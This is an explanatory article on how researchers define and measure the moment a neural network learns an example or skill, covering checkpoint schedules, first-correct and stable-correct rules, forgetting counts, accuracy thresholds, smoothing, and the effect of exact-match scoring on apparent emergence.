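# Measuring when a neural network has learned an example or skill

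## What does it mean to say that a network learned something at a particular moment?

A neural network is a computer program that uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. The input may be a photograph and the output the name of an animal. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The weights start out random, so the outputs are useless at first. Training gradually changes the weights until most outputs are right. During training, a network that could not tell a frog from a truck becomes one that can, and researchers often want to know when that happened. They have to infer this from tests, and their answer depends on how they test and what they count as learned.

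### How training proceeds

Training repeats a short cycle. The program runs a small set of examples, called a batch, through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and the program moves each weight slightly in that direction. Each cycle is called a step, or an "iteration" in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*. An epoch is one full pass through the training data, so with 1,000 examples and batches of 50, an epoch takes 20 steps.

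Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions, so 40 right out of 50 is 80%. The usual loss for classifiers and language models, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. A probability of 0.1 means a loss of 2.30, a probability of 0.5 a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 a loss of 0.11. Loss can fall while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the probability of "frog" for a picture of a frog climbs from 0.05 to 0.30 while "truck" stays at 0.40. The loss drops from 3.00 to 1.20, but the answer is still wrong because "truck" is still more probable than "frog".

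A run is one training of a network, with its own random starting weights and its own order of data, both set by a number called the random seed. During the run, researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, which they can test later. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Each run takes 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each and leaves 154 checkpoints: one before training, one at every power of two up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 on. If a model first gets something right at step 40,300, the earliest checkpoint that can show it is at step 41,000. Neighbouring checkpoints in that part of the run are about two billion tokens apart.

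Training runs that differ only in their seed usually end with similar accuracy but give different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared multiple-choice answers between Pythia runs with different seeds, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from around step 10,000. A claim that Pythia learned a certain question at a certain step therefore needs to specify the run.

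### From a trajectory to a single time

Call whatever is being timed an item. It can be one photograph, one word, or a skill with a set of test questions. The results for one item across all checkpoints, in order, are its trajectory. If the checkpoints come at times t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ and x(tₖ) is the result at time tₖ, then a learning time is the value of some function T:

T( x(t₁), x(t₂), …, x(tₙ) ) = one moment in training, or "not yet"

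The moment at which a network learned something depends on both its training trajectory and the researcher's definition of learning. For example, a network tested on an item every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 6,000 might get it wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right, right. A researcher who defines learning as the first right answer will correctly say step 3,000, and one who defines it as the start of unbroken success will correctly say step 5,000. Defining a learning time involves at least four choices, and papers do not always discuss all of them.

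When a network appears to have learned something depends partly on what is tested. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, conclude that language models learn the forms of words well before their meanings. They report that Pythia starts learning forms by about 100 million tokens and meanings only well after one billion. For forms, they tracked the probability of a correct ending against an incorrect one, such as "I love books" against "I love book". For meanings, they tracked how closely a model's internal vector for a word resembles its vector for the same word at the last checkpoint. This resemblance is perfect at the last checkpoint by definition, and it can keep rising as long as training changes the vectors, regardless of what the model can already do with the word. Models may well learn forms first, but the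 two dates come from different kinds of measurement, and testing meaning with questions might have given an earlier date for meanings.

Researchers also have to choose what counts as success. For a single prediction, a natural criterion is that the right answer has the highest probability. When the result is a score, they have to choose a threshold. *How2Everything* (2026) includes the following scores for OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, on a benchmark of how-to procedures from the web.

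| Step | 9,000 | 46,000 | 93,000 | 187,000 | 371,000 | 557,000 | 743,000 | 928,646 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.09 | 2.61 | 4.74 | 7.10 | 7.66 | 8.39 | 8.84 | 10.43 |

The moment of learning in this row is hard to identify because it depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 5, the learning time is step 187,000, and with a threshold of 10, it is step 928,646, almost five times as late. A sister model with one billion weights ended the same phase of training at 1.59, so it has no learning time at either threshold.

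Dating the moment of learning also requires deciding whether success must last. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places that moment midway between the first checkpoint at which a Pythia model gives the right next token and the checkpoint before it. The paper assumes that the model will not slip back later, and reports that this held in its data. The assumption makes it possible to use binary search instead of testing all 154 checkpoints. It would be a poor one for image classifiers, because *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) found that many images go from being classified correctly to incorrectly during training, some of them repeatedly.

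The last choice is the unit for measuring training time. A step, the obvious unit, is not a fixed amount of training. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a later family of open models, the 7-billion-weight model processes 4,194,304 tokens per step and the 32-billion-weight model processes twice as many. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) therefore lists the checkpoint at about 50 billion tokens as step 12,000 for the smaller model and step 6,000 for the larger. If both models learned something at that checkpoint, counting steps would make the larger one seem to have learned it twice as fast.

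Tokens are therefore the better measure of training time for comparing language models. Epochs work for image classifiers, which go through the same pictures many times, but they are nearly useless for large language models. The main phase of training for OLMo-2 7B, for example, is a single epoch of roughly four trillion tokens (*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, 2026), so epochs can't distinguish what the model learned early in that phase from what it learned late. Training time can also be measured in exposures, the number of times the item itself has come up so far. Within one run, steps and tokens always give the same order in which items were learned, but exposures can give a different order because common items accumulate them faster than rare ones.

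### One example or many questions

At each checkpoint, a network is either right or wrong on a single example, such as one photograph or one sentence to complete, while its performance on a skill is measured as accuracy over many questions. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured when models from several families learned 91 skills, using about 20 checkpoints per model. Some of these skills are simple, like turning "run" into "running", and others combine simple ones, like turning "run" into "RUNNING".

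When a skill is tested with only a few questions, measured accuracy can cross the threshold for "learned" early or late by chance. In Liu and colleagues' suite, one task has 1,000 questions, many have between 165 and 200, a good number have 20, and one has five. On the five-question task, a single lucky guess raises accuracy by 20 percentage points. If a model's true accuracy is 80% and the questions are a random sample, the standard error is about 9 points with 20 questions and a little over 1 point with 1,000.

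The questions that make up a skill need not be learned together. Baherwani and colleagues saw the probability of the right token jump abruptly for individual examples, but at different times for different examples of the same task, so they based their main analysis on one example per task. They suspect that a model may learn a procedure at one time and learn to recognise where it applies at various other times. Whatever the cause, if 100 questions flip from wrong to right at 100 different moments, the accuracy curve climbs gradually, with no sudden jump. The skill's learning time then summarises many separate events and may not coincide with any of them.

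In the same experiment, results varied between training runs of the same model size. On a copying task, all ten runs of the two largest Pythia sizes in the study (160 and 410 million weights) succeeded by the end of training, but at different times. At smaller sizes, some runs never succeeded.

### Items from the training data and items held out

A network can get a training example right because it learned a pattern that covers the example or because it memorised that one case. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, describes networks that end up classifying every training example correctly, including odd and mislabelled ones. If somebody has labelled a frog "truck", general knowledge of frogs won't produce the answer that training rewards. A network can't memorise a held-out item, which researchers keep out of the training data. To get that item right, it must generalise, which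 means applying what it learned from other examples to a new one.

Training items and held-out items can have very different learning times even for the same task. In grokking, accuracy on held-out items improves suddenly long after the training loss has stopped falling. Someone who timed only the training items would date the learning to when the loss stopped falling and miss the later improvement on held-out items.

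The order in which networks learn examples may also depend on whether memorising is the only way to succeed. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained collections of image classifiers and found that networks with the same architecture learned both training and test images in much the same order. When they shuffled the labels at random, leaving no pattern to find, different networks memorised the images in different orders.

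Training items and held-out items are harder to separate for language models. A question about the capital of Afghanistan may use wording that never appeared in training, but ordinary web text surely contains the answer. A correct answer is therefore partly recall, and when the model starts giving it depends partly on when and how often the fact appeared in training.

### Why the date matters

Hacohen and colleagues and, for language models, Liu and colleagues use learning times to argue that separately trained networks learn in a shared order. Toneva and colleagues used the record of learning and forgetting to choose which training images to discard, and found that networks did nearly as well without a large share of the images they seldom or never forgot. The record also helps to find mislabelled data. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection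 of small images in ten classes, networks forgot the images with changed labels most. Liu and colleagues also propose monitoring expensive training runs by checking whether a model acquires its skills ahead of or behind schedule.

The proposal for monitoring presupposes the shared order, but the strength of the evidence for such an order depends on how the moment of learning is defined. Across 45 pairs of language models, Liu and colleagues report a mean rank correlation of 0.81 when one fixed accuracy level is used for every model, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. When they instead set the level at a fraction of each model's own best result, the mean correlation fell to about 0.5. Only the function T changed between the two results, so it is unclear how much of an apparent shared order is a fact about the networks. *Logic Before Language* (2026) has already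 taken up the approach, comparing the order in which four variants of a model acquire 17 tasks.

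## When does an example count as learned if we look only at right and wrong answers?

The simplest trajectory records only whether the network got the item right (1) or wrong (0) at each checkpoint, which gives a string such as 00100011. Researchers use several rules to reduce this string to a number.

### Five rules

Let xₖ be the result at checkpoint k, and let n be the number of the last checkpoint. The most lenient rule takes the earliest right answer:

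first-correct time = the smallest k for which xₖ = 1

The first-correct time doesn't depend on anything that happens after checkpoint k, so an item that the network gets right only once, by luck, can have the same first-correct time as an item that it keeps getting right.

Asking for m right answers in a row filters out most isolated hits:

m-in-a-row time = the smallest k for which xₖ, xₖ₊₁, …, xₖ₊ₘ₋₁ are all 1

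An example still counts as learned if the model forgets it after the streak. How much training a streak covers depends on checkpoint spacing. On the Pythia schedule, three right answers in a row can span steps 1 to 4 early in the run or 2,000 steps later on.

A stricter rule requires success to last until the end of the run:

stable-correct time = the smallest k for which xₖ, xₖ₊₁, …, xₙ are all 1

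This rule accounts for later forgetting, perhaps too heavily, because a single error near the end delays the stable-correct time no matter how many correct answers came before it. Suppose a network reaches the point where it gets each of some items right 99% of the time, with independent errors at each checkpoint. The chance of no error on an item in the next 100 checkpoints is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For nearly two thirds of these items, the stable-correct time will therefore be later than the moment when the network reached that level. More frequent testing adds chances for both an early correct answer and a late error, so it tends to widen the gap between first-correct and stable-correct times.

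The remaining two rules give scores, not moments. One counts losses:

forgetting events = the number of k for which xₖ = 1 and xₖ₊₁ = 0

The number of forgetting events doesn't depend on when a lapse happens or how long it lasts, so 10111111 and 11110000 both contain one. An item the network never gets right has zero forgetting events, as does one it always gets right, so anyone ranking items by this count has to treat never-learned items separately.

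The other score is an average:

mean correctness = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Mean correctness is the same for 11100000 and 00000111, although the network has forgotten the first item and only just learned the second. If the network learns an item at checkpoint k and never forgets it, mean correctness over n checkpoints is (n − k + 1)/n, which is equivalent to a learning time. Hacohen and colleagues rank images by an "accessibility score", which is mean correctness averaged over many runs.

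### Six items at eight checkpoints

Here are the results of all five rules for six invented items, with m = 3 for the streak.

| Item | Results | First-correct | Three in a row | Stable-correct | Forgetting events | Mean correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 11111111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Q | 10010111 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.625 |
| R | 01111111 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.875 |
| S | 00011111 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.625 |
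| T | 00100011 | 3 | never | 7 | 1 | 0.375 |
| U | 00001000 | 5 | never | never | 1 | 0.125 |

Q ranks joint first by first-correct time but fourth by stable-correct time, behind P, R and S. S and T also swap order, because the network gets T right one checkpoint earlier than S but then gets it wrong for three checkpoints. Q and S have the same mean correctness. Q ranks last by forgetting events, below even U, which the network gets wrong seven times out of eight. T has a stable-correct time but no three-in-a-row time, only because the run ended before the network could get it right a third time in a row.

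Stable-correct times also depend on when training stops. If this run had ended at checkpoint 5, U (00001) would have a stable-correct time of 5, while Q (10010) and T (00100) would have none. Three more checkpoints reverse that order. An item has a stable-correct time only if its last answer is right, so the share of items that have one always equals the final accuracy. An item that is wrong at checkpoint 7 and right at checkpoint 8 gets a stable-correct time of 8 based on one answer.

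In real runs, whether an example counts as learned can depend a good deal on when training stops. *Hubble* (2025), which trained a set of language models for studying memorisation, inserted test material into the training data 256 times. Accuracy on this material rose until the model had seen all the copies, then fell. Many of these items would have a stable-correct time if the run stopped at the peak, but not if it continued. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports a similar reversal in OLMo 7B during further training on factual documents. With some training methods, accuracy on the facts rose to as much as 49% by epoch 2 and fell within a few epochs, even as the model kept getting better at predicting the text.

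### Forgetting in image classifiers

Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events for every training image in MNIST (handwritten digits), a version of MNIST with every image's pixels scrambled in the same way, and CIFAR-10. They called an image "unforgettable" if the network learned it at some point and never got it wrong afterwards. The images that were unforgettable in all five runs made up 91.7% of MNIST, 75.3% of scrambled MNIST and 31.3% of CIFAR-10. The share in any single run must be at least as high, because these figures exclude images that were unforgettable in only some of the runs.

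Hacohen and colleagues, however, report that a network rarely misclassifies an image again once it has classified it correctly. The two findings are compatible. Toneva and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, so five runs gave each image about 1,000 chances to be forgotten. If the probability of forgetting were only 0.1% each time, 63% of images would still be forgotten at least once. A rule that requires an unbroken record of correct answers can therefore exclude many images even when forgetting is rare at any one test.

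Toneva and colleagues tested each image only when its batch came up for training, just before the update, because testing every image after every update would have taken far too much computation. Each image was therefore tested once per epoch, and images in later batches were tested on a network that had trained for longer. The method misses any lapse that begins and ends between two tests of an image, so the counts are lower bounds. For CIFAR-10, training also used cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each picture. Successive tests of an image presumably used slightly different versions of it, which may have caused some of the flips.

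The forgetting counts were fairly stable between runs. Across ten seeds, the average correlation was 0.89 between the counts from two runs and 0.98 between the totals from two groups of five runs (1 would be a perfect linear relation). As a control, Toneva and colleagues shuffled the real updates to make random ones of similar size, and applied those instead. Images then had at most two forgetting events, and usually fewer than one, so chance drift in the weights probably doesn't explain the high counts.

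A high correlation across a whole dataset still leaves a lot of uncertainty about individual images. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained 40 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10 and computed several such scores, including forgetting events and stable-correct time. Even after they averaged each score over five runs, the typical image's rank differed between sets of five runs by 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score, which is 1,500 to 5,000 places among 50,000 images. Forgetting counts also can't rank the unforgettable images, because they all tie at zero.

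How often the network forgets an image is only partly related to how many presentations it takes to first get that image right. Toneva and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.56 between the two. The network got many forgettable images, like Q, right within the first three or four presentations.

### The network's final answer as the target

Hacohen and colleagues date learning to the epoch after which a model always gives an image its true label, which is a stable-correct time. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, define "iteration learned" similarly, but they compare the network's predictions with its own final prediction instead of the true label. An example therefore counts as learned once the network's answer stops changing, even if that answer is wrong.

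Suppose U is a photograph of a frog, and the network's eight answers are cat, dog, cat, cat, frog, truck, truck, truck. The network never learns U if we judge by the true label, but it learns U at checkpoint 6 if we judge by its final prediction. If it had answered "truck" all eight times, U would have the earliest possible learning time under the final-prediction measure, the same as P.

The two targets give the same time for every item that the network gets right at the end of training, so they can differ only on the items it gets wrong. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Toneva and colleagues had a test error of about 4%, so the choice of target could affect about 4 test images in 100. For a language model that fails half the questions on a benchmark, it could affect half of them.

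Baldock and colleagues defined iteration learned without using the true label because they wanted to compare it with prediction depth, which doesn't use the label either. Prediction depth measures how early in the network's layers its final prediction appears. Their rule for iteration learned also assigns a time to every item, so none is left as never learned. But it measures when an answer settles, which can happen very early even if the answer is wrong.

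The terminology makes this easy to miss. In their introduction, Baldock and colleagues describe the true-label version and credit it to Toneva and colleagues, but Toneva and colleagues' "first learning event" is a first-correct time. Kwok and colleagues give "iteration learned" as another name for the first time an example is learned without further forgetting. Definitions of "unforgettable" also differ. P, R and S all qualify under Toneva and colleagues' definition, because errors before the first success don't count. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes unforgettable examples as those the model classifies correctly throughout training, which, taken literally, includes only P.

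When training labels are wrong, whether and when an example counts as learned depends on which label is used for scoring. Baldock and colleagues randomised 40% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and found that networks at first tended to classify the mislabelled images by their original class, then switched to the random labels. A frog relabelled "truck" might have the trajectory 00111000 when scored against "frog" and 00000111 when scored against "truck". The same answers would then show the network learning the image early and losing it under the first label, but learning it late and keeping it under the second.

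### Lucky guesses

A network that picks at random among K answers is right 1 time in K. Hacohen and colleagues saw this before training began, when about 1/K of their models classified any given image correctly. These hits count as successes under the first-correct rule. If guesses at different checkpoints are independent, the probability of at least one hit in m checkpoints is

1 − (1 − 1/K)ᵐ

A model that guesses uniformly at random, independently at each of eight checkpoints, has a 57% chance of classifying an example correctly at least once when there are ten classes, 90% when there are four and 99.6% when there are two. With K classes, its first correct answer comes at checkpoint K on average. On a four-option test, first-correct times for questions that the model has not begun to learn will therefore cluster in the first few checkpoints.

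Guessing affects stable-correct times mostly near the end of the run. With K answer options, one unlearned item in K is right by luck at the last checkpoint and so gets a stable-correct time, but usually a very late one. With four options, only 1 unlearned item in 64 would be right by luck at all of the last three checkpoints.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. A network early in training may give the same answer to almost everything, and if that answer is "frog", almost every frog in the collection gets a first-correct time of 1. *Olmo 3* reports that on two-choice tests such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, language models usually swung between predicting the more common answer and the less common one. Its evaluations leave such tests out. When a model swings like this, it gets all the questions whose answer is "yes" right or wrong together, so their first-correct times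 show only when the model first defaulted to "yes".

Guesses also produce false forgetting. Suppose a model knows the answers to a third of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 50%. Between two checkpoints, with no change in what it knows, 2/3 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 12.5% of the questions will go from right to wrong, and as many will go from wrong to right. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, propose subtracting the flips expected by chance. For k options, their estimate of false forgetting is

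(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

In the example this gives 8.3%, which is too low. The formula treats a lucky guess as no more likely than any other answer to be wrong the next time, but a model that guessed once will probably guess again. The correction is still better than none, and it needs only the two accuracies and the number of options.

### Forgetting in language models

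An accuracy curve can hide a lot of forgetting, because the change in accuracy between two checkpoints is the share of questions that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong (*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, 2026). Li, Xu and colleagues give an example in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025). OpenR1-7B, a model fine-tuned (trained further) for reasoning, scored 56.6% on a set of olympiad problems, up from 42.5% for the model it started from. But the problems that the earlier model had solved and OpenR1-7B failed made up 9.2% of the set, so OpenR1-7B must have newly solved 23.3% of it.

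Li and colleagues also fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models, from a family released in 2024, and saved eight checkpoints per run. They compared the share of questions a model got right at one or more checkpoints (those with a first-correct time) with the share it got right at the last checkpoint (those with a stable-correct time). The results below are for the general 7-billion-weight model, trained by reinforcement learning.

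| Test | Right at some checkpoint | Right at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 58.7% | 39.7% |
| MATH-500 | 89.6% | 73.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 74.7% | 33.8% |

Across all six runs and these three tests, the gap between the two shares ranged from 6.4 to 56.1 percentage points. (The abstract calls this a share of final errors, but by the paper's definition it is a share of all questions.) The 56.1-point gap is weak evidence of forgetting because it comes from a run that ended at 25.3% on GPQA-Diamond, about what guessing would give on a science test with four options per question. Independent guesses at eight checkpoints would produce an even larger gap, of 65 points. The mathematics results are more convincing because a guess at an open-ended problem seldom succeeds. The gap was 15 to 19 points on OlympiadBench and 6.4 to 29.8 on MATH-500.

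Forgetting also happens during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) shows a model with 13 billion weights alternating between right and wrong answers to individual questions throughout its training. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that a model memorised some email addresses, forgot them, and then reproduced them at a later checkpoint, when new training text overlapped with them.

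*LMEnt* (2025) trained models on Wikipedia and tested one with a billion weights every 20,000 steps. That model kept learning and forgetting facts throughout, and it learned the largest share in the last 20,000 steps, so further training might have changed many stable-correct times. *LMEnt* also counted how often the answer to each question flipped between right and wrong across six widely spaced checkpoints. The more often it had flipped, the more easily a contrary statement in the prompt could override the final model's answer, which suggests that flips are more than noise in the test.

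A network can give a wrong answer without having lost what it learned. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a bilingual model fine-tuned only on English stopped producing French well before its internal representation of French decayed. During that interval, a little retraining restored its French almost at once. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model twenty facts one after another. For the facts on which the model then failed every question, 68.8% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later, which looks more like confusion between facts than complete forgetting. Temporary failures can also make a fact seem to have been learned later than it was. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that when a small OLMo 2 model trains on new facts, its recall of old ones collapses, recovers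 and then slowly erodes. Even without the later erosion, the collapse would move an old fact's stable-correct time to the recovery, however long the model had known the fact.

*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) therefore measures how well models recall facts after different numbers of exposures, instead of trying to find a critical moment for each fact.

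## What changes when learning is timed by a loss or accuracy threshold?

Accuracy on a set of questions and loss on a single example both pass through many values during training, so timing learning requires choosing a level that counts as learned. That level can be the same for every network, or it can depend on how well each network eventually does.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed level θ. If a(t) is the accuracy at checkpoint t, then

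absolute-threshold time = the smallest t for which a(t) ≥ θ

A relative threshold is a fixed fraction α of the best accuracy that the particular network reaches on the skill:

relative-threshold time = the smallest t for which a(t) ≥ α × (highest accuracy in the run)

The two rules can put the same skills in opposite orders. Suppose accuracy on two invented skills follows the formula

a(t) = A(1 − e^(−t/s))

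where A is the level that accuracy approaches and s sets how slowly it gets there. Skill X has A = 0.90 and s = 300, so it climbs slowly but ends high. Skill Y has A = 0.52 and s = 100, so it climbs fast but ends low. Solving for t gives s × ln(A/(A − θ)) for the absolute threshold and s × ln(1/(1 − α)) for the relative one.

| Threshold | X learned at | Y learned at | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 122 | 86 | Y |
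| 0.4 | 176 | 147 | Y |
| 0.5 | 243 | 326 | X |
| 0.6 | 330 | never | X |
| Half of own maximum | 208 | 69 | Y |
| 80% of own maximum | 483 | 161 | Y |

The time to reach an absolute threshold depends on both learning speed and final level. Y takes until 326 to reach 0.5 because 0.5 is 96% of its final level. This time is also very sensitive to the final level. If Y levelled off at 0.51, it would cross at 393, and at 0.53 it would cross at 287. In the relative formula, A cancels out, so the time depends only on speed and would be the same if Y levelled off at 0.05. Measuring when a model could do a task to a given standard requires an absolute threshold. A relative threshold is better for comparing speed, provided the final levels are reported next to the times.

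In *Logic Before Language*, the time taken to reach a threshold reflects both learning speed and final accuracy. Of its four model variants, the one that trains on logical derivations before ordinary text reaches 80% accuracy first. It also has the highest final mean accuracy over the 17 tasks, at 87.4%, compared with 80.3%, 77.3% and 76.8% for the others. A variant whose mean ends at 80.3% is unlikely to pass 80% early, and the two below it may never do so, however fast they learn at first. The early crossing is therefore good evidence that the first variant becomes more capable, but weaker evidence that it learns faster.

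An absolute threshold also has to be clearly higher than the accuracy expected from guessing. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on eight kinds of symbol task and counted a task as learned once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row. One task was to output whether the first of two numbers was less than, equal to or greater than the second. By this rule, the smallest network learned to compare two-digit and three-digit numbers at step 400, but one-digit numbers only at step 1,100.

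The threshold probably explains this odd order. Two random digits are equal 10% of the time, so a network that always answers "less" scores about 45%. Two random three-digit numbers are almost never equal, so the same fixed answer scores 49.9%, and a small chance variation in the test questions is enough to raise it to 50%.

Relative thresholds avoid this problem only if the researcher measures the fraction from chance level instead of from zero. They also depend on what happens later in the run. In the *How2Everything* scores for OLMo-2 7B, the best result is 10.43, and the model first passes half of that at step 187,000. If training had stopped at step 93,000, the best result would have been 4.74 and the learning time would have been step 46,000. If the network never gets anything right on a skill, its best accuracy is zero, so the threshold is also zero and the first checkpoint meets it.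 Without a separate rule, such skills are ranked as the first learned.

Liu and colleagues found that the order of skills was less consistent across models under relative thresholds. They suspect this is because a weak model can reach a set fraction of its own low maximum, such as 80%, early and without any real competence. They add that a stronger model may never meet the same criterion, but that can't be right as stated, since any model that reaches its best result has also reached 80% of it.

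### Noise and smoothing

If learning is timed by the first threshold crossing, an upward fluctuation in measured accuracy can trigger it too early. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model's true accuracy stays at 40%. On a test of 20 questions, the model still has a 24% chance of reaching the threshold at any one checkpoint. If the errors at different checkpoints are independent, it has a 75% chance of reaching the threshold at least once in five checkpoints. With 1,000 questions, that chance is practically zero. Tasks with small test sets will therefore tend to have earlier first crossings.

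With a relative threshold, noise still produces early crossings, but it also inflates the highest accuracy in the run, which raises the threshold and delays the crossing.

One remedy is to require several checkpoints in a row above the threshold, as Billa does. Another is smoothing, which replaces each value with an average of its neighbours. The example below applies two simple forms of smoothing to an invented trajectory.

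| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Average with both neighbours | – | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.68 | – |
| Average with the previous two | – | – | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the learning time is checkpoint 3 for the measured values, 6 with the first kind of smoothing and 7 with the second. The measured value at checkpoint 3 probably crossed the threshold by chance, so the later times are more believable. The second kind of smoothing gives a time one checkpoint after the first because it uses no values from later checkpoints.

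Smoothing can shift the measured time of learning when the change is sudden. If accuracy is 0 up to checkpoint 3 and 1 from checkpoint 4 on, averaging each checkpoint with its two neighbours gives 0.33 at checkpoint 3, 0.67 at checkpoint 4 and 1 at checkpoint 5. A threshold of 0.5 still gives checkpoint 4, but a threshold of 0.2 gives checkpoint 3, before the network got anything right, and a threshold of 0.8 gives checkpoint 5. Gaussian smoothing, a weighted average in which nearer checkpoints count for more, blurs jumps in the same way. Liu and colleagues use it to draw their learning curves.

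### The midpoint of a fitted curve

Researchers can also fit a smooth S-shaped curve to the whole trajectory and take the learning time from the curve. The usual choice is the logistic function:

a(t) = a_max / (1 + e^(−b(t − c)))

Here a_max is the level at which the curve flattens out, b is its steepness, and c is the midpoint, the step at which the curve reaches half of a_max. Suppose the best fit has a_max = 0.80, b = 0.01 and c = 400. The curve gives an accuracy of 0.10 at step 200, 0.40 at step 400 and 0.70 at step 600. The learning time is 400, because accuracy reaches half of 0.80 at that step. An absolute threshold of 0.5 on the same curve would give step 451.

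The midpoint is thus a relative threshold with α = 0.5, except that the maximum comes from the fit and not from the best checkpoint. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) uses the midpoint to measure how quickly recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, learn to add. The study also reports the fitted maximum, which separates learning speed from final performance. It fits each curve only up to its highest point so that later fluctuations don't distort the fit. As a result, the midpoint doesn't reflect any later forgetting.

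The halfway point has a precedent in research on children, where a word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of children produce it. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, adapted this to four language models and 611 words that young children learn. They measured surprisal, which is the loss expressed in base 2, so a word given a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. They averaged each word's surprisal over up to 512 occurrences in held-out text, fitted an S-shaped curve to these averages over training, and counted the word as learned when the curve was halfway between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest surprisal the model reached for that word. The comparison with children is loose because the 50% for a model is a point along one model's curve rather than a share of a population.

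The method assumes that the trajectory has one main rise, or one main fall for surprisal. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) found that word curves often level off partway. This plateau corresponds to predicting a word only from how common it is, before the model makes much use of context. One S-shaped curve fits such a trajectory badly, so the study fitted a sum of two. The sum describes the trajectory better, but a researcher then has to decide whether the word was learned at the first drop or the second.

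Some researchers time the start of the change rather than its midpoint. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next last time. They fitted connected straight lines to a score for this behaviour and took the first bend as the time of emergence. Under this rule, two skills that start improving at the same time but at different rates would have the same emergence time, even though their midpoints would differ.

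### The effect of the scoring rule

The shape of a trajectory depends on how the researcher scores the answers. Many tests use exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every token in it is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, the probability of getting an answer of L tokens entirely right is

exact match = p^L

For an answer of five tokens, this gives the following values.

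| Probability of each token | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

For five-token answers, exact match stays near zero until the model gets about half of the tokens right, then climbs steeply. It passes 0.5 only when per-token accuracy, p, reaches 0.87. If p rose steadily from 0 to 1 over 1,000 steps, exact match would reach a threshold of 0.5 at step 500 for single tokens, step 871 for five-token answers and step 933 for ten-token answers. The model would seem to learn the skill with longer answers later and more suddenly, although it improved on every token at the same rate.

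*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models would not predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of how they were scored. Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size, but when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was gradual.

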